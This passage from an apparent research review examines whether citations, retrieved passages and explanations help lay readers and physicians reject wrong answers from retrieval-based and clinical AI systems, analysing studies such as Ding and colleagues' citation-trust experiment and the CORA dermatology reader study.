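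*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested a cache on 200 questions about business data, including 146 for which reusing a stored answer would have been wrong. All 146 passed the similarity filter, but a second check, which compared details such as the region and time period, rejected every one. The cache also missed 7 of the 54 questions it could have answered, which is acceptable if the alternative is a confident wrong answer. In medicine, a similar check would need to compare age, pregnancy, kidney function and many other patient details.

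*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that reuses a stored answer to a similar question only if a new search finds much the same passages, those passages have not changed, and most of the answer's words appear in them. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a cache that relied on similarity alone gave wrong answers to 15–35% of questions in five of six tests. The extra checks reduced this to zero but cut the share of questions answered from the cache from at least 40% to 6% or less.

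Shah's results are less relevant to the Lyme disease example than they may seem. The wrong answers include mistakes the model made when it first answered a question, so even exact repeats had a 15% error rate. In the remaining test, which used similar questions that needed different evidence, the simple cache made no errors, so the checks could not improve on it. The check on the answer's words, which accounted for nearly all of the benefit, could also fail for the pregnant patient, because a passage warning against doxycycline in pregnancy contains the word "doxycycline" and the stored answer would pass.

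### Checking the match

A clinician checks a cited passage by asking whether it establishes the claim. This check is pointless when a system returns a stored answer unchanged, because the claim and the source are the same text. She instead has to compare her question with the one already answered, consider anything else she knows about the patient, and decide whether a difference would change the answer.

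A clinician can quickly spot a difference in wording between two short questions, but deciding whether it matters may require knowledge that neither question contains. Comparing the two questions shows only that one patient is pregnant, so a clinician who doesn't know that doxycycline can harm a fetus would have to look it up. A passage about Lyme disease might include that warning, so a careful reader could catch the error without already knowing the risk. The name of a national health institute beside the answer is a good reason to trust it as general information, but it isn't evidence that the questions match.

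None of these studies tested whether readers notice a bad match. In the 2019 evaluation, a doctor, a medical librarian and a researcher in medical informatics graded the answers with the help of on-screen reference answers, which a clinician using the system would not have. A direct test would show clinicians stored answers to questions that either match their own or differ in one important detail, and count how often they reject the unsafe answers. A comparison group would see the same answers without the stored questions, to test whether showing the questions makes a difference.

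## How sources change trust, and how often readers open them

Readers can use a source to catch a wrong answer only if they look at it, but its presence can make the answer more convincing even if they don't. Studies of how readers respond to sources mostly measure trust, and a few also record whether readers looked at the sources.

### A tool for checking or a sign of credibility

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, draw on two ideas about what a citation does. The first is the philosopher Annette Baier's view of trust as the opposite of monitoring, so that a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and goes home. On this view, a reader who uses a citation to check an answer is showing doubt. The second is social proof, the tendency to take other people's endorsement as a sign that something is sound. On this view, a citation makes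 an answer more credible to readers because an outside source appears to back it.

The two accounts lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If a citation is a tool for checking | If a citation is a sign of credibility |
|---|---|---|
| The reader doesn't look at the source | Trust changes little | Trust rises |
| The source has nothing to do with the answer | Trust falls among readers who look | Trust still rises among readers who don't look |
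| There are five citations instead of one | The reader has more chances to find a problem | Trust rises further |
| The answer is wrong | Readers who look reject it more often | Readers accept it more often |

The result in the top row, a rise in trust from unopened citations, fits both accounts. Ding and colleagues argue that being able to check a source may reassure readers who never do so. A study could separate the two accounts by naming the source in plain text with no way to open it. If trust rose just as much, the chance to check could not be the reason.

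### Valid and random citations

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each of them type in ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered, and the website cut each answer to at most three sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations. Some saw valid citations, defined as the top Google results for the finished answer. Others saw random web addresses from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as numerals, and participants had to move the mouse over a numeral to see its web address. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

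Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, which is evidence against the idea that each extra citation acts as a further endorsement. After adjusting for participants' age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, but still 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

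Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but the evidence for this is weak. Estimated trust was 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study reports no direct test of this difference across all answers, but it does report one for answers whose random citations participants checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

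The analysis also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Someone who rates one answer generously probably rates the next one generously too, so the published standard errors are too small. If they were twice as large, the effect of valid citations would still be just over two standard errors from zero, but the effect of random citations would be less than one standard error from zero.

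The lower trust in answers with random citations is hard to explain. Valid and random citations looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over a numeral, which happened for fewer than one in ten cited answers. If half of those answers had random citations, each check would have had to lower trust by about 2.4 points to bring the random group's average down by 0.27 points. But trust in the checked answers with random citations was only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers, and trust in later answers did not fall after a participant had checked a random citation. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the 110 people who got valid citations and the 87 who got random ones.

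None of this shows whether the small increase in trust was misplaced. It did no harm if nearly all of GPT-4's answers were right, but Ding and colleagues did not grade them. Participants also chose their own questions, so there was no set of known wrong answers for them to accept or reject.

### Trust among physicians

Physicians also report more trust in systems that show sources, but in the main studies the systems being compared also gave different answers. *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a RAG chatbot for urology that includes in-text references and previews each source passage. Thirty urologists assessed both systems on ten cancer cases.

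The urologists rated UroBot higher than ChatGPT on source verifiability (84% vs. 35%) and source attribution (74% vs. 30%), and they consistently trusted it more. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or did not exist, and 83% did not point to a specific section. UroBot's references led to the right subsection and page of the guideline.

However, UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often than ChatGPT's, at 73% against 50%. A urologist who ignored every source and trusted only the recommendations she knew to be correct would still trust UroBot's more often, by 23 percentage points. The preference for UroBot could come from better answers, better sources or both, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

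The difference in correctness is probably real. In *Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model*, an earlier test with 200 examination questions, UroBot scored 88.4% and GPT-4o alone scored 77.6%. But in the trial, the urologists judged correctness themselves with the references in front of them. A precise guideline reference may have made some recommendations look more correct than they were. A better trial would show urologists the same UroBot answers with and without the references, and include some answers the researchers knew to be wrong.

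A study of agentic AI has the same problem. An agentic system can use tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works through a case. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 model on 315 cases, both with and without tools. Three physicians split the cases and compared the two versions' written reasoning without knowing which version had tools. They preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 cases (84%). Using the physicians' notes and the tool records, Yan and colleagues identified the model's citing of literature or guidelines as the main reason for the preference in 119 of those cases.

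This result doesn't show whether visible sources increase trust, because the tools also changed what the model recommended. In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can cause dangerous narrowing of the airways in people with asthma, and switched to verapamil, which was the reference answer. A physician could prefer the second response because it cites a guideline or because it is safer. Across all the cases, the model was right 35% of the time with tools and about 22% without.

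Yan and colleagues also asked the physicians to rank three models' final answers on every case by how willing they would be to adopt them, and counted a wrong answer ranked first as overreliance. Overreliance was 24% with tools and 27% without. But one answer had to come first even when all three were wrong, so a physician might have ranked a wrong answer first and still refused to act on it.

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank case analyses from different models. The ratings show which analyses physicians find capable, but not what effect adding sources to the same analysis would have.

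### How often readers look

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one during the session. More citations made checking more likely: 59 of the 101 people shown five citations per answer checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one. Five citation numbers also take up more of the screen than one, so the mouse may have passed over them by accident more often.

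The 9.8% figure probably overstates how many sources people read, because moving the mouse over a numeral to see a web address counted as a check, whether or not the person opened the page. On the other hand, participants had little reason to check, since they earned two dollars for a task that typically took 17 minutes and nothing depended on whether the answers were right. A clinician about to prescribe a drug has much more reason to check, though often less time.

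Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), in *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, tested whether the design of the page could encourage people to open medical sources. They wrote eight health scenarios with answers drawn from reliable sources, and built eight layouts. The layouts varied in three ways:

- The answer was a single paragraph followed by its references, or each sentence had its own reference beside it.
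- The links were plain text or had icons to make them stand out.
- The related pictures ran across the page or down the side.

The participants were eight summer interns, from incoming college students to graduates. Each saw every scenario and every layout once. They were told to explore the answer and the evidence until they felt able to act, then choose an action from a list. The website recorded every click.

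People did not open the evidence consistently with any layout. Even when instructed to explore it, the eight participants followed a link in only 20 of 64 cases. Three of them did so in 16 of their 24 cases, and the other five in 4 of their 40.

| | The three who followed links regularly | The other five |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they followed a link | 16 of 24 | 4 of 40 |
| Trusted the answers, according to the exit survey | None | All |
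| Best decisions, out of eight | 5 each | 2 to 4 |
| Total time on the answers | 15 to 49 minutes | 5 to 14 minutes |

Gayen and colleagues report that the three participants who followed the links made better decisions. This is only weak evidence, because the study had eight participants and the differences between individuals' decision scores were not statistically significant. The three also spent the most time on the task, so general effort might explain both the clicks and the scores. Knowledge is a less likely explanation, because one of the three had the lowest score on a health literacy test and another tied for the highest. The study can't show whether the links helped anyone catch a mistake, because the answers were meant to be right.

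Five of the eight interns followed a link in scenario 1, and none did in scenario 8. If the interns took the scenarios in numerical order, they may have tired of checking, but the scenarios also differed in difficulty. Ding and colleagues looked for a similar decline over their ten questions and found none.

The interns preferred a full paragraph with plain links at the end. Their least favorite layout put a reference beside each sentence, which is awkward for designers because that layout makes claims easier to check. Seven of the eight also said it made no difference to them whether a person or a machine had produced the answer.

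A system can avoid some of this by showing the relevant passage on the screen, so readers don't have to open the source. The kind of text matters, though. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that retrieved passages helped people check facts from science news faster, while explanations written by a language model encouraged misplaced trust.

### Doubt as the reason for checking

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The study's summary describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which suggests that checking caused the decrease. Baier's idea implies that people check answers they already doubt. Ding and colleagues recorded who checked but did not control it, so their data fit either explanation. Both may be true, since a doubtful reader who finds an irrelevant web address has more reason to doubt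 the answer.

The other evidence tends to suggest that doubt comes before checking. Ding and colleagues found no general loss of trust after readers checked a citation, even when the citation was random. In the study of interns, the three people who regularly followed links were the only three who said they did not trust the answers, although they said so only at the end. An experiment could settle which comes first by requiring a randomly chosen half of readers to open the source before rating the answer.

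If clinicians open sources mainly when an answer already seems wrong, the sources help them confirm suspicions but do little to expose errors that look reasonable. For example, a doctor who remembers nitrofurantoin as a standard choice in pregnancy has no reason to open the source when a system wrongly recommends it at 38 weeks.

*When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes how this works in practice for one doctor, Junsheng Sun, a general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years of experience. For three months he kept notes on his use of an assistant built into his hospital's office software, and the two authors chose three cases to analyse.

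In the simplest case, a patient felt tired after taking the antibiotic moxifloxacin, and the doctor asked the assistant whether the drug could be responsible. The answer agreed with the known side effects, and he used it as a quick reminder. The next case concerned a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some drugs destroy red blood cells. The assistant called the same drug both "not recommended" and "generally safe", and cited mostly public web pages of uneven quality. The contradiction prompted the doctor to check the answer, but the citations were not good enough for that, so he turned to drug references he already trusted.

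The third case took far more work. For a hospital patient with a complicated illness, the assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, above acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The hospital team and an outside specialist favoured myelitis and treated the patient for it. When the doctor later uploaded more of the patient's records, the assistant cited a specific MRI finding to support its answer. He did not remember seeing the finding in any radiology report and thought the assistant had invented it. After searching the records, he found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

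The finding was in the records, but the assistant had not given the source document or its date. A label such as "neurology note", with a date, would have spared the doctor most of the search. The doctor would also have known how much weight to give the finding, since a remark in a consultation note is not the same as a radiologist's formal report. Sun and Sun describe the problem as a shift from thinking about the patient to auditing the assistant.

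These are one doctor's notes on his own practice, so they can't show how often any of this happens. He checked hardest where he disagreed most, and his longest search found that the phrase in question was genuine. If a wrong answer had matched his expectations, he would have had no reason to start a search.

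## Experiments on whether lay readers catch wrong answers

Testing whether evidence helps people catch wrong answers requires showing them answers known to be wrong and counting how many they reject. Several teams have done this with members of the public. In most of their experiments, an "explanation" is text written to support an answer, separate from any links or retrieved passages.

### Explanations and sources tested separately

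*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that best separates the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who evaluated retrieval for medical questions.) In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, it gave one answer alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources and one with both. The researchers did not tell participants how often Theta was wrong, and instructed them not to search the web themselves.

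The questions came from children's books of surprising facts. One was whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the trench). The researchers tried 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. ChatGPT wrote fluent explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Perplexity, a search engine built on a language model, supplied the sources, which were real, on topic and mostly accurate.

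The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were right.

| What Theta showed | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

With only two possible answers, the last column is also the share of wrong answers that participants rejected.

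Explanations made people agree with Theta more often both when it was right (up 11.0 percentage points) and when it was wrong (up 4.6 points). For right answers, explanations multiplied the odds of agreement (agreements divided by disagreements) by about 1.8. The rise for wrong answers, taken alone, could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

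Sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with its wrong answers by 10.0 points. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, although Kim and colleagues do not list the rise for right answers among their significant results. With sources and no explanation, people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 out of 7 with the bare answer to 5.43, though about two-thirds of the final answers given with sources were wrong.

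Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit, lowering the share of wrong answers people rejected from 31.8% to 23.1%. People also opened the sources slightly less often with an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, while the 45 who always did accounted for more than half of the cases in which a source was opened. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the difference between the first two groups may partly reflect how careful they were. They spent an average of 2.11 minutes on cases where they opened a source and 1.08 minutes on cases where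 they did not.

Most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still accepted the answer. This may be partly because the researchers collected the sources by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, so the results may have favored that answer. The same can happen when a RAG system searches with its own draft answer.

People check sources more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 participants talked through their reasoning on video calls while they used ChatGPT, and they checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases that included sources (64%). A trial that observes clinicians at work could therefore overestimate how often they check.

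Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. People rejected only 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

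### Earlier experiments

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already testing whether explanations expose errors. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) designed explanations that mark the sentence containing the answer and link phrases in the question to phrases in that sentence that refer to the same thing. For the question of who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, the explanation links "the film" to the title in a sentence that names Hayao Miyazaki as writer and director. If a system named the author of the original novel instead, the markings could show that it had confused the two works.

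Lamm and colleagues divided 354 people into three groups to judge answers from a pool of 50 right and 50 wrong ones. Everyone saw a passage with the answer highlighted. One group saw nothing more, another also saw the relevant sentence highlighted, and the third saw the full explanation, which the researchers had made by hand. The groups caught about 45%, 47% and 50% of the wrong answers, with the first figure calculated from the published averages. Only the full explanation had a statistically clear effect on how often people caught wrong answers. It also made people reject more right answers after the researchers adjusted for differences between raters and questions, although the raw share of right answers accepted hardly changed.

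The low rate of detection matters more here than the small gain. The raters had all the text they needed to check an answer in one passage on the screen, and they knew that about half the answers were wrong. They still marked about 71% of the answers as right.

The gains look much larger in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), but the explanations there served a different purpose. Crowdworkers rated 60 answers about Covid-19, taken from public health agencies' websites, as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Two people rated each answer in each of four settings.

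| What accompanied the answer | Ratings that matched the original label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% |
| A summary written by a model | 74.2% |
| An explanation written by a model | 81.7% |
| An explanation written by a person | 88.3% |

These explanations were verdicts on the answers, and one, for example, opened with the judgment that the answer was irrelevant to the question. The human-written explanations also came from the same feedback as the labels that defined a correct rating, so the 88.3% largely measures how clearly one person conveyed an opinion to another. The summary contained no verdict, and its five-point gain is six more matching ratings out of 120. Li and colleagues do not report results for right and wrong answers separately, so the gain could have come from either.

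In *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text*, Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022) showed 500 people answers to ten questions, such as how many songs John Lennon wrote for the Beatles. Five answers gave the right number and five gave a wrong one. People recognized the wrong numbers as wrong 28% of the time when they saw only the number, 45% when they also saw examples of the things counted, 53% when they saw a snippet of source text, and 45% when they saw everything at once. Ten questions are too few to support firm conclusions about the exact size of these differences.

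### Passages, explanations and arguments for both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared passages with explanations written by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Eighty crowdworkers, split evenly into five groups, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool readers. The model received ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and its explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

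The table gives the share of people's judgements that were right, split by whether the model's explanation had the right verdict. Groups that did not see the explanation are split the same way, so the rows compare the same kinds of claims.

| What people saw with the claim | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
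| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read the explanation were about as accurate overall (74%) as people who read the passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

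The passages helped readers less on claims the model got wrong than the overall score suggests. Readers judged 54% of those claims correctly, barely better than guessing. Poor retrieval explains some of this, since a bad search can both mislead the model and leave out the evidence that would expose its mistake. But the published figures imply that the passages contained all the necessary evidence for about 32 of the 44 claims the model got wrong. Ten passages ran to almost 1,900 words, so readers who took two and a half minutes must have skimmed.

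The group that saw passages and explanations citing them by number was closest to people using a RAG system with citations. Its members caught 43% of the model's mistakes. Of those who did so, 63.5% relied on the passages and 15.9% noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. Among people who had only the explanation, self-contradiction was the most common clue (40.7%).

The group that saw both sides read one argument from the model that the claim was true and another that it was false. Compared with reading one explanation, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims the model had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right. Both differences are statistically significant. Because the model had been right on 78% of claims, people did slightly worse overall with both arguments (about 69%) than with one explanation (74%).

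People usually chose the more convincing argument, and the model could invent support for either side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. The argument in favour repeated the wrong ranking as if Wikipedia confirmed it, while the argument against correctly put him fifth. Sometimes the model failed to argue its assigned side, and the two arguments then agreed. This useful clue decided 26.9% of the judgements, but a newer model that can argue well for any position might not provide it.

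These groups were small, and each person saw only four or five mistaken explanations on average. The comparison between passages alone and passages with explanations is also hard to interpret because only the explanations included the model's verdict. The gap between 54% and 43% could reflect the verdict, the text supporting it or both. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because all their participants saw Theta's answer.

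In three experiments, people caught more wrong answers when they saw only source material than when they also saw additional support for the answer: 31.8% versus 23.1% for Theta, 54% versus 43% for the Wikipedia claims, and 53% versus 45% for the count questions. By a rough calculation, only the Theta difference is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the repeated pattern is still a reason to doubt that adding an explanation to a citation makes an answer safer.

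### When checking costs less than solving

Fok and Weld's maze illustrates their claim that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to verify than to work out. They compare such tasks to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings (3 to the power of 20), but a person can verify a proposed colouring by checking each link once, which takes 40 checks if the network has 40 links.

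This argument accounts for the main result of the Theta experiment. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and an explanation from the model that gave the answer provides no independent way to check it. People rejected more wrong answers when they had sources to check them against. The results for snippets in the count experiment also fit this argument.

The Wikipedia claims appear to be the kind of factual question, answerable from a trusted source, on which Fok and Weld expect explanations to work. But accuracy was 73% with passages, 74% with explanations and about 77% with both. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so each group would have done at least as well on average by copying them.

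Fok and Weld's account could still fit these results if the claims were hard to verify. Each required at least two sentences of evidence, which might be anywhere in ten passages, and Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a matter of degree. But this defense would mean judging verifiability after the results are known, as Fok and Weld did when they sorted earlier studies. A stricter test would measure in advance how long people take to check an answer and how long they take to work it out themselves, then predict which explanations will help.

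The experiments also show that readers often accept wrong answers even when the answers are easy to check. Comparing 213 million with two-thirds of 430 million takes a few seconds, and the passages in the *QED* study were short, but readers still accepted most of the contradictory answers in one experiment and about half of the wrong answers in the other. The theory requires only that readers be able to check an answer, not that they actually check it.

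### From lay readers to clinicians

None of these experiments recruited clinicians, and most participants were online workers with little at stake. Clinicians know much more about the subject, but relying on prior knowledge can also lead to mistakes. In the Wikipedia experiment, the most common reason among people who rejected a correct explanation was personal knowledge or a guess (46.4%).

Most people get the Theta questions wrong. With no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78% of wrong answers and only 67% of right ones, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The detection rates therefore apply mainly to errors that fit what the reader already believes. The nitrofurantoin answer would be such an error for a doctor who doesn't know the warning about late pregnancy. A doctor who knows it would probably do far better than these participants, whatever the system displayed.

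The question format also limits the comparison. Each question had only two possible answers, so a participant who rejected a wrong answer from Theta automatically had the right one, whereas a clinician who rejects a drug still has to choose another. Participants also never had to judge whether a general recommendation suits a particular patient, as many clinical questions require. Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks in which explanations usually do not allow verification. They mean explanations that show which features influenced a prediction, so their conclusion does not necessarily apply to a cited guideline.

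The share of wrong answers was also unusually high, at half in most of these experiments. This changes which display appears best overall, although it does not bias the detection rates. The next table applies the Theta results to 100 questions, 90 of which the system answers correctly, assuming people respond to each answer as they did in the experiment.

| What the system shows | Right final answers if the system is right on 50 | Right final answers if it is right on 90 | Wrong answers accepted if it is right on 90 |
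|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5 | 62.7 | 7.8 |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7 | 72.1 | 8.3 |
| Answer and sources | 52.6 | 69.2 | 6.8 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5 | 74.2 | 7.7 |

People answer most accurately with sources alone when the system is wrong half the time. Once the system is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation leads to more right answers, even though people also accept more of its wrong answers. A hospital that wanted the highest accuracy would therefore add the explanation, while one that wanted the fewest wrong answers accepted would show sources alone. People who use a system that is usually right may also become less watchful, which an experiment with eight questions and no feedback cannot detect.

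The experiments did not record what participants thought before they saw the system's answer, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from them. The physicians who tested CORA, by contrast, answered each question first. Comparing groups shows the average effect of a display, but not how often people abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one with convincing support.

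## Experiments on whether physicians catch wrong answers

In the CORA reader study, 46 physicians answered each dermatology question before they saw the system's answer. This let Chanda and colleagues count how often the physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one that came with citations. Other experiments with clinicians have tested advice without sources, or advice with written or visual explanations.

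### The CORA reader study

The physicians came from 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had practised for at least ten years since completing it. The invitation did not mention that some of the system's answers would be wrong. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, in three steps:

1. She read the question and chose an answer.
2. She saw the option CORA had chosen and up to five texts it cited. She marked each text as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, and the instructions told her to do this regardless of whether she thought the answer was right.
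3. She kept or changed her own answer.

A language model that was not given CORA's chosen option had highlighted the relevant sentences in each text. The display hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than its publisher's reputation.

The required ratings gave physicians a reason to look at every source, which readers seldom do in ordinary use. The study therefore tests how physicians judge a source they are shown and whether they act on that judgement, but it can't show whether they would open one on a ward. The whole session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, which left less than two minutes per question.

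Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised accuracy over the 736 decisions from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts also break down the results by who was right at first.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 decisions, 467 still right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 still right |
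| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right |

In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians were right 52% of the time (48) before seeing its answer and 34% of the time (31) after. Overall accuracy rose despite this fall because CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions.

The physicians made 128 errors in their final answers. In 61 of these, they had rejected a correct answer from CORA, and in 17 they had replaced their own correct answer with CORA's wrong one. In another 44, the physician and CORA had both been wrong from the start. The other six are harder to explain, because both had been right. Copying CORA every time would have produced fewer errors (92), but it would have lost all 48 correct answers that only the physicians had.

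### When the citations looked supportive

The physicians treated CORA's answers very differently depending on how they had rated the sources.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right at first, kept the answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

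Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but almost always kept it when no source seemed to. Without splitting cases by whether a source seemed to support the answer, RAIR is 64.3% and RSR is 64.6%, and neither figure shows this difference.

Apparent support was still a useful sign that an answer was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two judged a citation supportive. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions with support and 65.8% of those without. These percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had apparent support, so a physician who checked only the answers without support would have missed almost half of CORA's mistakes.

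Chanda and colleagues call this pattern "grounding miscalibration", meaning that how well supported an answer looks is a poor guide to whether it is right. They reason that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, but a source could have done so if it was itself wrong, applied to a different patient, or was newer than the answer key. Most of the questions came from existing collections of exam questions, and some of the keys may be out of date. No independent expert rated the sources, so the study can't separate physicians who misread a text from those who correctly read a misleading one.

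### How the gain depends on the system's errors

The gain in accuracy depends on how often only one of the two is right, and on how the physician responds in those cases:

gain = (cases where only the system is right × RAIR − cases where only the physician is right × (1 − RSR)) ÷ all cases

For CORA, this gives:

(171 × 0.643 − 48 × 0.354) ÷ 736 = (110 − 17) ÷ 736 = 12.6 percentage points

The observed gain was 11.8 points. It differs from the formula's result because in six decisions the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, which the formula assumes never happens. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these switches. Doubts about the citations can't account for most of them, because the published percentages imply that in four of the six the physician had judged that a source supported the answer she then dropped. The physicians may have had second thoughts or misclicked.

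The formula also shows what would happen if the system were wrong more often. In the study, each right answer from CORA produced 0.171 corrections on average (110 ÷ 644), and each wrong answer cost 0.185 right answers (17 ÷ 92). If the system is wrong in a share e of cases and physicians respond as they did in the study, then:

gain = 0.171 × (1 − e) − 0.185 × e

The table applies this formula to several error rates. Its last two columns repeat the calculation with the RAIR and RSR for answers that looked supported and for answers that didn't, assuming that the appearance of support caused the difference in the physicians' behaviour.

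| Share of system answers that are wrong | Gain at the observed rates | Gain if every answer looked supported | Gain if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.3 points | 17.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 12.5% (as in the study) | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 2.9 | −1.4 | 3.7 |
| 50% | −0.7 | −6.8 | 2.4 |

At the observed rates, the system stops helping once it is wrong about 48% of the time. Comparing the last two columns, citations that always look convincing lead to higher accuracy than citations that never do, as long as the system is wrong in fewer than about 28% of cases. Above that, citations that never convince physicians lead to higher accuracy. A developer who judged a fairly accurate system by average accuracy alone would therefore have a reason to make its citations look persuasive, even though physicians would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

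CORA's error rate would probably be higher in a clinic than the study's 12.5%, because the study used only questions for which the system had rated its own evidence sufficient. On questions from new case reports, the same language model with CORA's retrieval was wrong 38% of the time. At that error rate, the formula gives a gain of 3.6 points. That gain is only illustrative, because physicians would also find those cases harder and might become more cautious as they noticed mistakes.

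### Whether the citations changed the physicians' minds

The difference between keeping 35% and 92% of right answers is large, but the citations may not have caused it. Chanda and colleagues did not control which wrong answers had convincing sources. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources more generously. Similarly, a physician who was sure of her first answer might have both kept it and found fault with the sources, even if the sources didn't affect her decision.

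The published figures allow a rough check on whether physicians rated sources more favourably when they already agreed with CORA. When CORA was right, physicians who had chosen the same answer judged at least one source supportive in 401 of 473 decisions (85%), compared with 121 of 171 (71%) for those who had chosen a different answer. This is consistent with agreement influencing the ratings, but the difference could also arise if easier questions had clearer sources.

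When CORA was wrong, the ratings hardly depended on the physician's first answer. Physicians whose first answer was right judged a source supportive in 23 of 48 decisions (48%), and those whose first answer was wrong did so in 23 of 44 (52%). Some of the second group had presumably chosen the same wrong option as CORA, so if agreeing with CORA strongly affected the ratings, the gap should have been wider. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

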